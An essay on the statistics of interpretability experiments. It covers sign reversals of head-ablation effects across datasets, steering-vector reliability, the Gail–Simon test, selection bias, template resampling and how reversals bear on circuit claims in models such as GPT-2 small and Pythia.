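A trend that reverses when data are split into groups may look like Simpson's paradox. *De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026) distinguishes two causes of the paradox. One is confounding, where a third factor influences both who gets a treatment and how they fare. In the paper's example, participants in a job training programme earned less than non-participants overall, but more within both the Black and non-Black groups. This happened because Black people had lower incomes on average and were more likely to join. The other cause is that the treatment has different effects on different groups.

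Confounding can't explain a reversal in an ablation experiment, because researchers run the same prompts with and without the component. The overall effect therefore always lies between the group effects, so it can't have the opposite sign to both, as it did in the training example.

Comparisons between prompts can be confounded when researchers don't intervene on the model. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of easy and hard prompts, and a head is active on 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones. When the head is active, the model answers 95% of easy prompts and 50% of hard ones correctly. When it is inactive, the model answers 90% and 40% correctly. Overall accuracy is then 54.5% with the head active and 85% with it inactive. The head looks harmful because it is mostly active on hard prompts, even though accuracy on both kinds is higher when it is active.

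### Steering vectors

The best measurements of how an intervention's effect varies between prompts come from steering vectors. A steering vector is a vector that researchers add to the residual stream to push a model towards some behaviour, such as honesty. The vector is the same for every prompt, so any difference in its effect must come from the prompt.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, studied 40 datasets of questions with two possible answers, one of which showed the target behaviour. For each training question, they recorded the residual stream at the answer token with each answer filled in and took the difference. They averaged these differences to get a steering vector. They then added the vector to the residual stream on new prompts, using seven multipliers from −1.5 to +1.5, and measured how steeply the logit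 difference between the two answers rose with the multiplier.

Every dataset had some prompts on which the logit difference fell instead, and on several datasets it fell on almost half of the prompts. The slopes on some datasets formed two clusters, and in some cases one cluster had negative slopes. The average slope on such a dataset depends on the sizes of the two clusters, as in the mixture formula.

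Tan and colleagues found that part of the variation came from how the answers were labelled. On some datasets, the vector worked better when the desired answer was "A", and on others when it was "B". They found a similar bias between "Yes" and "No". Balancing the training data did not prevent these biases. The vector's average effect could therefore change with the share of "A" answers in the test set, even if the questions stayed the same. The biases explained much of the variance on some datasets but very little on others.

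The variation also seems to come more from the data than from the model. Tan and colleagues tested two chat models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B, and the datasets that were easy to steer in one were mostly easy to steer in the other (rank correlation 0.77).

A year later, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, repeated the measurement on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B. They trained vectors with seven kinds of prompt and tested each one on 500 new questions per dataset. All seven kinds had a positive effect on average across the datasets, but about a third of all prompts moved in the wrong direction. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

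They found two properties of the training data that predict this share. The first is how well the individual differences agree in direction with the steering vector. Suppose the differences all have length 1, and 60% point one way while 40% point the opposite way. Their average has length 0.2 and points in the majority's direction, so it pushes the wrong way for the other 40%. If the proportions in the training data were swapped, the vector would reverse, and so would its effect on every test prompt (at least for small vectors). The mixture of prompts can therefore affect the result both when researchers build the intervention and when they test it.

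The second property is how well the activations for the two answers separate along the line between their means. On datasets that are hard to steer, the two sets overlap. In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which is based on the same datasets and model, Braun (2025) concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

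Both properties describe a whole dataset, so we can't use them to predict which prompts will go wrong. We also can't establish a sign reversal by sorting the prompts by whether they moved the right way, because that sorting guarantees opposite signs. We would have to define the groups by something known before the intervention, such as the letter of the desired answer.

### The Gail–Simon test

Medical statisticians have a similar problem when a treatment seems to help some patients and harm others. They call this a qualitative interaction. In a quantitative interaction, the effect differs in size but not in direction.

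*Statistical aspects of prognostic factor studies in oncology* warns against concluding that two groups differ because an effect is significant in one and not in the other, since the second group may have had too few patients. A standard interaction test avoids this mistake by checking whether the two effects differ, but it doesn't test whether they have opposite signs. It would detect a difference between ablation effects of −2.0 and −0.3 nats, even though the head helps in both cases.

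Gail and Simon published a test for opposite directions in 1985. It works like this:

1. Divide each group's effect by its standard error to get a z-score.
2. Square the z-scores of the groups with positive effects and add them up. Do the same for the groups with negative effects.
3. Call the smaller of the two sums $Q$. If all the effects have the same sign, $Q$ is zero.
4. Conclude that the direction differs between groups if $Q$ is larger than a critical value.

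The test needs strong evidence on both sides, so a huge positive effect can't make up for a doubtful negative one. For $G$ groups, the p-value, in the form given in SAS's *The FREQ Procedure*, is

$$p = \sum_{h=1}^{G-1} \binom{G-1}{h}\frac{1}{2^{G-1}}\,P(\chi^2_h > Q)$$

where $\chi^2_h$ is a chi-square variable with $h$ degrees of freedom. With two groups, this reduces to half of $P(\chi^2_1 > Q)$, as Hudson and Shojaie (2020), in *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine*, also show. Setting it to 5% gives a critical value of 2.71, which is 1.645 squared. The test therefore finds a reversal when the two effects have opposite signs and each is more than 1.645 standard errors from zero.

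Two 90% confidence intervals on opposite sides of zero are enough to establish a reversal at the 5% significance level, so each estimate must be at least 1.645 standard errors from zero, not the 1.96 that a 95% interval uses. A false alarm is most likely when one true effect is large and the other is exactly zero. If the large effect is positive, its estimate will pass the threshold almost every time, and a false alarm then occurs only if the other estimate falls below −1.645 standard errors, which has a probability of 5%. If both true effects are zero, the false-alarm rate is only 0.5%.

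The earlier example of a sign reversal had ablation effects of −0.40 (95% interval −0.55 to −0.25) and +0.20 (+0.10 to +0.30). Dividing the width of each interval by 3.92 gives standard errors of 0.077 and 0.051. The squared z-scores are about 27 and 15, so $Q$ is 15 and the reversal is clear. If the second effect were +0.03, with an interval from −0.05 to +0.11, $Q$ would be only 0.5.

This version of the test assumes that the two estimates are independent, as they are when the datasets share no prompts. Miller, Molinari and Stoye (2024), in *Testing Sign Congruence Between Two Parameters*, show that the threshold of 1.645 also holds if the estimates are positively correlated, or negatively correlated down to about −0.75. For stronger negative correlations, the threshold rises towards 1.96. Such correlations could easily arise in interpretability when researchers make one dataset by editing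 the other. For instance, if a copy-suppression head suppresses some words more than others, it will help most on those words when the copied statement is false and hurt most on them when it is true.

### Low power and the choice of scale

The test misses many real reversals. Boos, Brownie and Zhang (1996), in *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction*, considered a trial at ten medical centres with an 80% chance of detecting a treatment's average benefit. If the treatment does as much harm at two centres as it does good on average, the test has at most a 35% chance of detecting the harm. If it does that much harm at only one centre, the chance is at most 22%. Failing to detect a reversal is therefore weak evidence that the effect has the same direction everywhere.

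Interpretability researchers can often add prompts more easily than doctors can add patients to a trial. Suppose the true effects on two datasets are $+e$ and $-e$, and effects on individual prompts have standard deviation $s$. Detecting the reversal 80% of the time takes about $8.4\,(s/e)^2$ independent prompts per dataset. For $e = 0.05$ and $s = 0.5$, that is about 840 prompts per dataset.

The result can also depend on the scale used to measure the effect. Boos and colleagues give the following estimates, with standard errors in brackets, from a trial that Gail and Simon used as an example. The last three rows follow from the formulas above.

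| Group of patients | Difference in share disease-free after three years | Log relative hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.163 (0.079) | +0.531 (0.208) |
| 2 | −0.114 (0.069) | −0.266 (0.182) |
| 3 | −0.047 (0.061) | −0.030 (0.206) |
| 4 | −0.151 (0.055) | −0.724 (0.207) |
| Sum of squares, positive effects | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Sum of squares, negative effects | 10.9 | 14.4 |
| p-value | 0.088 | 0.030 |

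At the 5% level, the same trial shows a reversal on one scale but not on the other. The choice of test can also matter on a single scale. *Simultaneous directional inference* (2023) reports the same 0.088 for the first column, but a different test of the same hypothesis gives 0.040. Anyone who tries several scales and tests before choosing one will find too many reversals.

A related claim is that a head matters on one dataset and does nothing on another. Hudson and Shojaie argue that no useful test of this exact claim exists, because data can never show that an effect is exactly zero. They propose testing whether one effect is more than some multiple of the other, such as ten times. Researchers can support this weaker claim for heads whose effect seems to vanish on a second dataset.

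### The cancellers

The test helps clarify the antonym result for Pythia 410M, where heads that opposed the right answer on rule tasks seemed to support it on antonyms. Wang chose six of these cancellers using the hierarchical task. Removing them on the modular task raised the logit difference by 0.327 nats (95% interval 0.244 to 0.410), which gives a standard error of about 0.042 and a squared z-score of about 60. Because Wang chose the heads on a different task, selecting for large effects is unlikely to have inflated this estimate much.

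On antonyms, removing the same heads lowered the correct word's logit by 1.56. Wang gives no interval for this figure, but with 100 prompts, it would fail the test (a squared z-score below 2.71) only if the effects on individual prompts had a standard deviation above about 9.5 nats. That is very unlikely for six heads, so noise isn't a serious objection to the antonym effect. The change of metric between the two tasks, described earlier, remains an objection that a significance test can't address.

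The comparison between antonyms and capitals uses the same readout but is statistically weaker. Removing the six heads raised the right capital's logit by only 0.14, again with no interval. That increase would pass the test only if the standard deviation across 100 prompts were below about 0.85 nats. The limit might be lower still, because Wang built the prompts from only 50 countries and their capitals, and prompts that share a country aren't independent.

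For head L11H4 alone, Wang gives intervals on both vocabulary tasks. The effect is −0.069 on antonyms, with a squared z-score of about 11, and −0.005 on capitals. Both estimates have the same sign, so $Q$ is zero and L11H4 shows no reversal between these two tasks. We can't run the test on the GPT-2 negation result without an interval for xNot360.

### How selection exaggerates effects

The Gail–Simon test assumes that researchers chose the heads without looking at the data they use in the test. If they chose the heads with the largest measured effects on the discovery set, those measurements will tend to be too large, by an amount that depends on how much noise the choice of prompts adds to each one.

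Even if none of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had any effect on a task, the largest measured effect would be about +0.13 nats on average, assuming independent errors and a standard error of 0.05 nats for each measurement. On new prompts, the head that produced it would be equally likely to have a positive or a negative measured effect.

More realistically, true effects vary between heads. Suppose they follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation $\tau$, and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$. If we measure an effect $m$ for one head, we should expect its true effect to be

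$$m \cdot \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

With $\tau = \sigma = 0.05$, a head with a measured effect of +0.10 has an expected true effect of only +0.05. If we measure it again on a new sample of the same size and the same kind of prompts, the result will be negative about 21% of the time, even though the first measurement was two standard errors above zero. If true effects vary five times as much as the noise, the expected true effect is only 4% smaller than the measured one.

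A weak head's effect can therefore seem to reverse on almost any second dataset. To guard against this, researchers can set aside part of the original data, measure the effect of removing the chosen heads on that part, and compare it with the effect on the second dataset.

Searching many heads for a reversal can also turn up false ones by chance. If all 144 heads had a strong effect on one dataset and none on the other, we would expect about seven false reversals at the 5% level. If no head had any effect on either dataset, we would expect about 0.7. One safe correction is to divide the 5% level by 144, which raises the critical value from 2.71 to about 11.5.

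### An audit of head ablations

Huang's audit of head ablations shows that these checks can change a conclusion substantially. The full set of experiments on GPT-2 small took less than four minutes on an ordinary processor.

Huang first fixed the bug described earlier, so that the code zeroes a head's slice before the output matrix mixes the heads. Huang also wrote automatic tests to check that the code zeroes only the requested slice and that removing the intervention restores the original output exactly. For the average head, the old and corrected code gave effects that differed by 0.067 nats, a large error compared with the average effect of a typical set of random heads, which is about 0.03 nats.

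Huang chose and tested the heads using the average log-probability of the right answer, because accuracy is near its ceiling on the copying task and at its floor on addition. In the copying task, the model sees four unrelated words, a full stop, and the first three words again, and has to supply the fourth. GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of these right, but none of the comparison problems, which are additions of two numbers up to 20. The average log-probability was −0.83 nats on copying and −7.44 on addition, so it could rise or fall on either task.

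Huang used 100 prompts to choose the five most helpful heads and tested those heads on 100 other prompts. Three are in layer 0, one is in layer 1 and one is in the last layer. To judge whether their effect was unusual, Huang compared it with two kinds of control, each drawn 1,000 times. One was five heads drawn at random from the whole model. The other had the same number of heads from each layer as the chosen five but excluded those five. The second control matters because early heads may be important for almost any task.

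The table shows the average effect of removing one head and the range that covers the middle 90% of the draws. Negative values mean the heads help. Huang repeated the experiment on DistilGPT2, a smaller model with six layers.

| Heads | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen heads | −0.412 | −0.586 |
| Random heads | −0.029 (−0.113 to +0.033) | −0.080 (−0.231 to +0.026) |
| Random heads from the same layers | −0.051 (−0.098 to −0.001) | −0.054 (−0.128 to +0.017) |

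In GPT-2 small, none of the 1,000 draws of either control matched the chosen heads, so the p-value is 0.001, the lowest that 1,000 draws can give.

The controls took little extra work because Huang had already measured all 144 heads one at a time and only had to average different sets of five. The comparison therefore doesn't measure the effect of removing all five heads together, which self-repair could make quite different from the sum of their individual effects.

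Huang also tested whether the chosen heads matter more for copying than for addition. In GPT-2 small, their average effect on copying was 0.139 nats larger, so they also helped with addition by about 0.27 nats. The gap shrank to 0.056 nats in a larger run with 500 prompts per task, and random heads often had gaps at least that large. In DistilGPT2, the gap was 0.492 nats, and none of the 1,000 random sets of heads matched it. The test therefore supports the claim that the chosen heads matter more for copying in DistilGPT2, but not in GPT-2 small.

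Researchers could use the same kind of control for a sign reversal. They would measure the effect of removing each of 1,000 random sets of heads from the same layers on both datasets, and count how many sets reverse in the same direction with effects at least as large as those of the chosen heads. If many do, the reversal is weak evidence of anything specific to the chosen heads. For example, almost any damage to the model might raise the score on one dataset, perhaps because the model is below chance there.

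Huang names several limits of the audit, including its use of only zero ablation and a single split of the data into halves. All the copying prompts also have exactly the same form, so the confidence intervals show how the effect varies with the words in the prompts but not with their layout.

### Resampling templates

When prompts come from several templates, an ordinary bootstrap can make an effect look far more certain than it is, because it treats prompts from the same template as independent. If each template supplies $m$ prompts and the effects of two prompts from the same template have correlation $r$, the variance of the average is larger than for independent prompts by a factor of

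$$1 + (m-1)\,r$$

Suppose a dataset has 800 prompts, 100 from each of eight templates, the effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, and $r$ is 0.2. The factor is then $1 + 99 \times 0.2 = 20.8$, so the 800 prompts carry about as much information as 38 independent ones. The correct standard error is 0.081 nats, while treating the prompts as independent gives 0.018. An average effect of +0.08 nats is therefore one standard error from zero, but would appear to be 4.5. A reversal that depended on this effect would fail the Gail–Simon test with the correct standard error and easily pass it with the smaller one.

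Resampling the templates first, as Dahiya and Blondin did, takes this into account:

1. Draw eight templates at random from the eight in the dataset, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For each template drawn, draw 100 of its prompts, also with replacement.
3. Average the effects of all 800 prompts.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the averages.

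The same method works when prompts share something other than a template. For Wang's vocabulary tasks, one would resample the word pairs.

Whether to resample templates depends on the claim. If a researcher claims only that a head helps on these eight templates, resampling the prompts within each one is enough. For a claim about negation or copying in general, the templates are a sample of all the ways to phrase the task, so the researcher also has to resample the templates to include the uncertainty from choosing them.

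Eight templates are too few for a very reliable bootstrap, so it also helps to report the effect for each template. If the effect were equally likely to be positive or negative on each template, all eight would have the same sign less than 1% of the time. A five-to-three split would suggest that the average depends on which templates the researcher wrote.

Generating more prompts from the same templates hardly reduces the standard error. In the example above, even an unlimited number of prompts from the eight templates would only reduce it from 0.081 to 0.079. Keeping the total at 800 prompts but spreading them over 32 templates would reduce it to 0.043.

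## What a reversal does to a circuit claim

Suppose a reversal holds up: both effects are clear of zero after resampling the templates, and the metric isn't to blame. What it refutes depends on what the researchers had claimed. A paper that ablates some heads on a dataset D, finds that the score falls, and calls the heads a circuit could be making any of these claims, from weakest to strongest:

| Claim | After a confirmed reversal |
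|---|---|
| The heads affect the output | Survives |
| Removing the heads hurts performance on D | Survives |
| The heads compute function f | Survives only if f is consistent with both signs |
| The heads are the model's mechanism for the behaviour in general | False in its usual sense |

That the heads affect the output, and that removing them hurts on D, are measurements, and a second dataset can't undo them. A claim about function is different because it has consequences for new data. Copy suppression implies that ablation should hurt where the copied token is wrong and help where it is right, so a reversal between two such datasets supports it. "These heads help the model respect negation" implies that ablation should hurt wherever the model has to respect negation, so a confirmed reversal would refute it. (The negation heads of GPT-2 haven't reached that point, since their effect on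 xNot360 may be zero.)

The model does better on the second dataset without the heads, so they can't be how it produces the behaviour there, and the general claim fails. The claim holds only if a circuit includes everything that influences the behaviour, whether it helps or hurts. The 26-head circuit for the Mary and John task fits this looser definition, since it includes the two heads that lower the score of the right name.

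Papers often word their claims more strongly than their experiments support. In *Position*, a paper on causal inference in interpretability, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) compared wording with evidence in 50 papers. They used Judea Pearl's ladder, which runs from association, through the effects of interventions, to counterfactuals (what would have happened in one particular case). Ablation measures the average effect of an intervention over a set of prompts, but words such as "encodes" or "the circuit" suggest a claim higher on the ladder. Of 185 claims, 53.5% could be read as stronger than the method supports, and the average for circuit-discovery papers was 64%. Language models did most of the annotation, and seven of them agreed only moderately. When Joshi and colleagues excused claims whose only fault was a conventional phrase like "the circuit", the figure fell to 47%.

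They also consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable, which seems too strict for a neural network. A researcher can run the same prompt with and without a head, whereas a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. It is harder to predict how removing the head would affect prompts that nobody has run.

### Is an effect in either direction evidence of involvement?

A reversal still shows that the heads are causally involved, since removing them changes the output on both datasets. But we may learn little about these particular heads from this, because almost any large intervention changes the output.

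In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) chose groups of heads by where they attend, replaced their outputs with averages, and compared the damage with that from ten random sets of heads in the same layers. On a task that involved continuing sequences such as the days of the week, removing the five chosen heads from OLMo 1B, an open model, lowered accuracy by 80.5 percentage points. All five were in layer 0, and removing five random heads from that layer lowered accuracy by 57.5 points on average, so most of the damage had little to do with which heads Xu chose.

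Removing random heads can also improve accuracy. In Pythia 1B, removing five heads that attend to the right name raised accuracy on the Mary and John task by 7 points. Removing random sets raised it by 2.7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4.0, so the gain from the chosen heads isn't unusual.

This comparison needs more than one random set. For another group of heads in OLMo, removing Xu's first random set raised accuracy by 5 points, while removing the chosen heads lowered it by 32, which Xu describes as an infinite difference in specificity. Across ten random sets, accuracy fell by 6.6 points on average, so removing the chosen heads lowered it about five times as much.

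*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) separates generic from specific effects with a simple calculation. The experiment copies activations from a run in which a model makes a decision into a run in which it explains that decision, using source prompts with two different cues. If the effects are $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$, the generic and specific parts are

$$G = \frac{\Delta_1 + \Delta_2}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad C = \frac{\Delta_2 - \Delta_1}{2}$$

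When the cue was an expert recommending an impossible option, the generic part was clearly different from zero but the specific part was only +0.0012, so the patch disturbed the model without transferring any information about the cue.

The same split applies to the effects of one ablation on two datasets. If the effects are −0.40 and +0.20, the shared part is −0.10 and the part that differs is 0.30. The part that differs is larger than the shared part exactly when the two effects have opposite signs. Damage that lowers every score by the same amount therefore can't produce a reversal. But damage that destroys information can produce one if the model was below chance on one dataset, so we still need a comparison with random sets of heads.

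### Are roles relative to the task and the metric?

Another response is that a head has a role only on a given task with a given metric. For example, the heads that oppose the right label on rule tasks seem to support the right antonym. Wang concludes that heads that carry task information can be useful overall even when some of the associated computations oppose individual answers.

Xu's measurements on Pythia 1B add new candidates. One task uses prompts like "Alice lives in Paris. Bob lives in Rome. Alice lives in". Removing five heads that attend to the cities raised accuracy from 49.0% to 86.4%. Before the removal, the right city outranked the wrong one on only 73.2% of prompts, so the model must have become both better at choosing between the cities and less likely to produce some other word. Removing any one of the five heads alone raised accuracy by 13 to 23 points.

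Three of these five heads belong to groups that help on other tasks. L8H5 is in a group whose removal lowered accuracy by 69 points on completing a range of years, and L8H7 and L12H1 are in a group whose removal lowered it by 33 points on the Mary and John task. These results don't establish that any single head's effect changes sign, because the groups differ from task to task. Removing each of the three heads alone on both tasks would show whether it does.

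Whether heads look important also depends on the metric. In OLMoE, a model that routes each token through a few of its many MLPs, removing five heads that attend to the repeated name barely changed accuracy on the Mary and John task (+0.6 points) but reduced the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95.

Even the list of important components can depend on the intervention. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) corrupted prompts by adding noise to the token embeddings, and the circuit it found in GPT-2 small changed with the amount of noise. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) points out that even when a circuit's structure is fixed, the inputs it receives from the rest of the model depend on the replacement value. But this dependence isn't inevitable. Kadu and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that a circuit that works well under one kind of intervention would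 do worse under another, and vice versa, but the results didn't meet their criteria.

The relative view is right that a head "helps" or "hinders" only relative to a chosen right answer and metric. It would be wrong to extend this to every description of a head, because a head's role would then only restate the measurement. We can say which token L10H7 reads and which logit it lowers without mentioning the right answer, and use that description to predict whether the head will help on a new dataset. Nobody has a description like that yet for the Pythia heads above.

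### Does the role have to transfer?

A stricter standard is that if a head carries a particular computation, we should be able to move its output into another prompt and see the computation move with it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral. The prompts covered arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke ran four tests on the heads:

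1. **Necessity.** Does zeroing the heads damage one kind of prompt more than the others?
2. **Decodability.** Can a simple classifier tell from the heads' outputs what kind of task the prompt sets?
3. **Repair.** After the ablation, does putting a head's original output back into the same prompt undo the damage?
4. **Transfer.** Does a head's output from, say, an addition prompt make the model add when pasted into a subtraction prompt?

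Qwen's heads for clock times did well on the first three. Zeroing the top five lowered the right answer's log-probability by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. Restoring the leading head, L0H0, at the prompt's token positions repaired 82% of the damage. Moving its output from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209 nats, but an output from a prompt with the same operation as the target raised it by 1.338. The first increase is therefore not evidence of a successful transfer, since the patch made several candidate answers more likely whichever operation it came from.

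Other heads had almost no effect when moved, or pushed the wrong way:

| Prompts | Head | Damage repaired in the same prompt | Change in the source answer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, digits | L0H5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | L8H11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparisons | L6H4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | L25H12 | 102% | +0.001 |

Quirke ran the full transfer test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and prompt type, and no head transferred a computation cleanly.

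A failed transfer could also mean that the test can't detect a successful one. Quirke checked this by adding a known task direction to Qwen's residual stream. This raised success on a comparison task from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but success stayed at 0% when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The transfer tests on heads all involve a competing instruction too. In a small model trained on addition and subtraction, a similar intervention did override the instruction, raising success from 4% to 94% (the best control reached 33%). However, only one of three training runs produced a model suited to the test. The failed transfers therefore don't rule out a portable signal for the operation, which could be in the MLPs or spread over many heads.

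I think transfer is the right test for a claim that a head carries the choice of operation, but not for every claim about what a head does. L0H0 is in the first layer, where a head can read only tokens and their positions, so its output is unlikely to contain a complete instruction to add. It may still do something the model needs for time arithmetic. A head can also fail to transfer even if its ablation effect never changes sign, so the test doesn't replace a second dataset.

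To help explain a reversal, researchers could pair prompts from the two datasets that have the same right and wrong answers, then paste a head's output from the prompt where it helps into the prompt where it hurts. If the head now helps, the datasets differed in its output. If it still hurts, later layers probably use the same output differently. As a control, pasting in an output from another prompt in the *same* dataset should leave the sign of the head's effect unchanged.

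### When should an effect carry over?

Joshi and colleagues recommend borrowing the idea of transportability from causal inference. A causal effect is transportable if what we know about two settings justifies applying a result from one to the other. For example, we may be able to predict a drug's effect in older people from a trial in young adults if we know how the effect varies with age.

*Adapting, Fast and Slow* (2025), which studies when learned mechanisms can be reused, formally defines two variables as different if either the rule that produces them or the distribution of outside influences on them differs. Within a single language model, the rules are the same because the weights are the same. The outside influences are the prompts, which change between datasets, so using the same model does not guarantee that an effect will carry over.

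If we can sort prompts into types $z$ such that the ablation effect depends only on the type, the weighted sum for mixed datasets becomes a prediction. It combines each type's average effect in the first dataset, $E_1(z)$, with its share of the second, $P_2(z)$:

$$E_2 = \sum_z P_2(z)\,E_1(z)$$

This requires that each type has the same average effect in both datasets and that every type in the second dataset occurs in the first. The metric and the rule for choosing the replacement value must also match.

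The invented copy-suppression head from earlier shows how this works. When the model gives the copied token a probability of 50%, ablating the head changes the right answer's log-probability by −0.18 nats if the copied token is wrong and +0.22 if it is right. On a dataset where the copied token is right 30% of the time, the average change is −0.06. From those prompts alone, we can predict that the sign will reverse, with an effect of +0.22, on a dataset where the copied token is always right.

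The prediction fails if the model is much more confident in the copied token on the second dataset, because the effect of removing the components also depends on that confidence. We would then have to define the prompt types by confidence as well. We can't make the prediction at all if the copied token was wrong in every prompt of the first dataset, because we would have no estimate of the effect on prompts where it is right.

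Finding the right types is the hard part. Once we know them, we can use transportability to work out what follows, but we can't tell from the first dataset whether we have missed one. Joshi and colleagues list as an open question whether such criteria can predict which prompts an edit to a model will generalise to.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, a separate paper with the same short title, want researchers to state the assumptions behind their causal claims, as economists do. They list three for activation patching:

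- **Circuit completeness:** the chosen components account for all the causal pathways.
- **Pathway exclusivity:** the patch doesn't activate a pathway that is normally dormant.
- **Metric sufficiency:** the metric captures the property of interest.

None of the ten papers they read had a section on such assumptions, though six discussed them in part. They report the same result for a further audit of 30 papers, but its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't have found such a section.

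All three assumptions can hold even when an effect reverses. L10H7's opposite effects don't require an incomplete circuit, a dormant pathway or a bad metric. To generalise from one dataset, researchers also need to assume that the effect has the same sign on all the prompts the claim covers.

Lin and Liu acknowledge that sections on assumptions could turn into boilerplate, so they want reviewers told to distinguish substantive assumptions from a checklist filled in as a formality. For each core assumption, they ask authors to test it, show how the conclusions would change if it failed, or say what finding would count against it. A confirmed reversal counts against a claim that a head supports a behaviour in general.

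### Does the circuit itself change between datasets?

Researchers can also search for a circuit on each dataset separately and compare the results, rather than testing the same components on different datasets. *Certified Circuits* (2026) raises the concern that the circuit a method finds changes with the dataset used to define the behaviour, which could mean the method has picked up accidental features of the data.

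*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a circuit for each prompt in the Mary and John task. The method starts with the heads that directly affect the answer. For each head, it removes signals from earlier components until the head's attention falls below a threshold, which identifies the signals that make the head attend where it does. It then repeats this for the earlier heads.

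In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters according to whether the repeated name came first or second. In Pythia 160M, they fell into a larger number of smaller clusters according to wording. Head L9H9 in GPT-2 copies the right name to the output in both orders, but the signals it receives differ greatly between them. When the right name comes second, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", several earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair. When the right name comes first, L9H9 relies on more general cues about repeated structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, so they are only suggestive.

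A head's function can stay the same while the function of the circuit around it changes. For example, removing the heads that mark the second item might hurt performance a lot in one name order and only a little in the other. A dataset with equal numbers of both orders would hide the difference.

But different circuits don't always mean different mechanisms. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a task of copying sequences of unrelated words. The researchers used words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed condition, and ran each extraction three times. Two circuits from the same band shared slightly more connections than two from different bands. In Pythia 1.4B, for instance, the average overlap (shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit) was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands.

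The differences had little to do with word frequency. Adding the connections found only in one frequency band to the core shared by all conditions raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on that band. In the four larger models, connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the gap between that core and the full circuit. Circuits extracted repeatedly from the same band also differed widely but worked equally well on each other's test data.

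The tests could have detected a real difference. In small models that the researchers trained to use two separate rules, the same procedure found circuits that differed in structure and function. But the procedure compares connections without distinguishing token positions, so it could miss a difference that lies only in where in the sentence a mechanism acts.

Comparing circuits therefore requires running each one on the other dataset. This can still miss a sign reversal, because a circuit can transfer well while containing a few heads that help on one dataset and hurt on the other.

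Xu studies whether claims about circuits generalise across models. For each task, the table shows the group of heads that Xu identifies as most important and the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when Xu removed that group.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | Previous-token heads, −82 | Heads attending to the repeated name, −32 | Heads attending to the right name, −18 |
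| Complete a range of years | Heads attending to the start year, −69 | Heads attending to the start year, −1 | Previous-token heads, −6 |
| Continue a sequence | Heads attending to the latest item, −38 | Heads attending to the latest item, −81 | Previous-token heads, −58 |
| Recall who lives where | Heads attending to the right city, −16 | Previous-token heads, −32 | Previous-token heads, −38 |

(The figure for Pythia in the last row leaves out heads that mainly attend to the first token. Without that filter, removal raised accuracy by 37 points, as described above.)

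Previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, are the main group in five of the 12 combinations, and their effects on recalling who lives where are similar in OLMo and OLMoE. Xu therefore overstates the variety in concluding that no two combinations share the same main group of heads with a similar effect. But removing previous-token heads on the Mary and John task changed accuracy by −82 points in Pythia, +6 in OLMo and +26 in OLMoE. These results refute the general claim that previous-token heads support this task, though they aren't a sign reversal as defined here, because the heads belong to different models.

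The rise in OLMoE is weak evidence about how the model chooses between the names. The model already preferred the right name to the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, so nearly all of the gain must come from prompts where some other word had ranked first. Xu also reports that GPT-2 small prefers the right name on only 57% of prompts, while earlier studies found 99% or more. The prompts or the scoring must differ, so repeating the comparison on the original prompts would be worthwhile.

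### What a paper should report

Readers need more than two effects and their confidence intervals to judge what a reversal means for a circuit. The following would let them check most of the explanations above:

1. **The exact claim and its scope.** This includes the model, the prompts, the replacement value and the metric, and whether the claim is about an effect, a function or the mechanism in general. "A circuit" is usually more accurate than "the circuit".
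2. **The predicted sign on the second dataset, written down before the experiment.** A function that predicts a reversal gains support from it. A function that someone adjusts afterwards to fit both signs needs a third dataset.
3. **The effects of random sets of heads from the same layers, on both datasets.** At least ten sets would be better than one, given how much Xu's controls varied.
4. **The effect on each type of prompt, with that type's share of each dataset.** Readers can then work out what the effect would be on a different mixture, including one of their own.
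5. **The effect of each head alone as well as the group.** One of the five Pythia heads whose individual removal improved recall of who lives where, L7H2, is also in the filtered group whose removal made it worse.
6. **The results of running each dataset's circuit on the other dataset,** if the researchers searched for circuits separately. Several extractions per dataset would show how much circuits differ when the data don't.

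A claim of this kind about L10H7 might read: "In GPT-2 small, this head lowers the logit of an earlier token when the model is about to repeat it. Ablating it raises the logit difference on Mary and John prompts, where that token is the right answer. We predict that ablating it will lower the logit difference on prompts where the repeated token is wrong."
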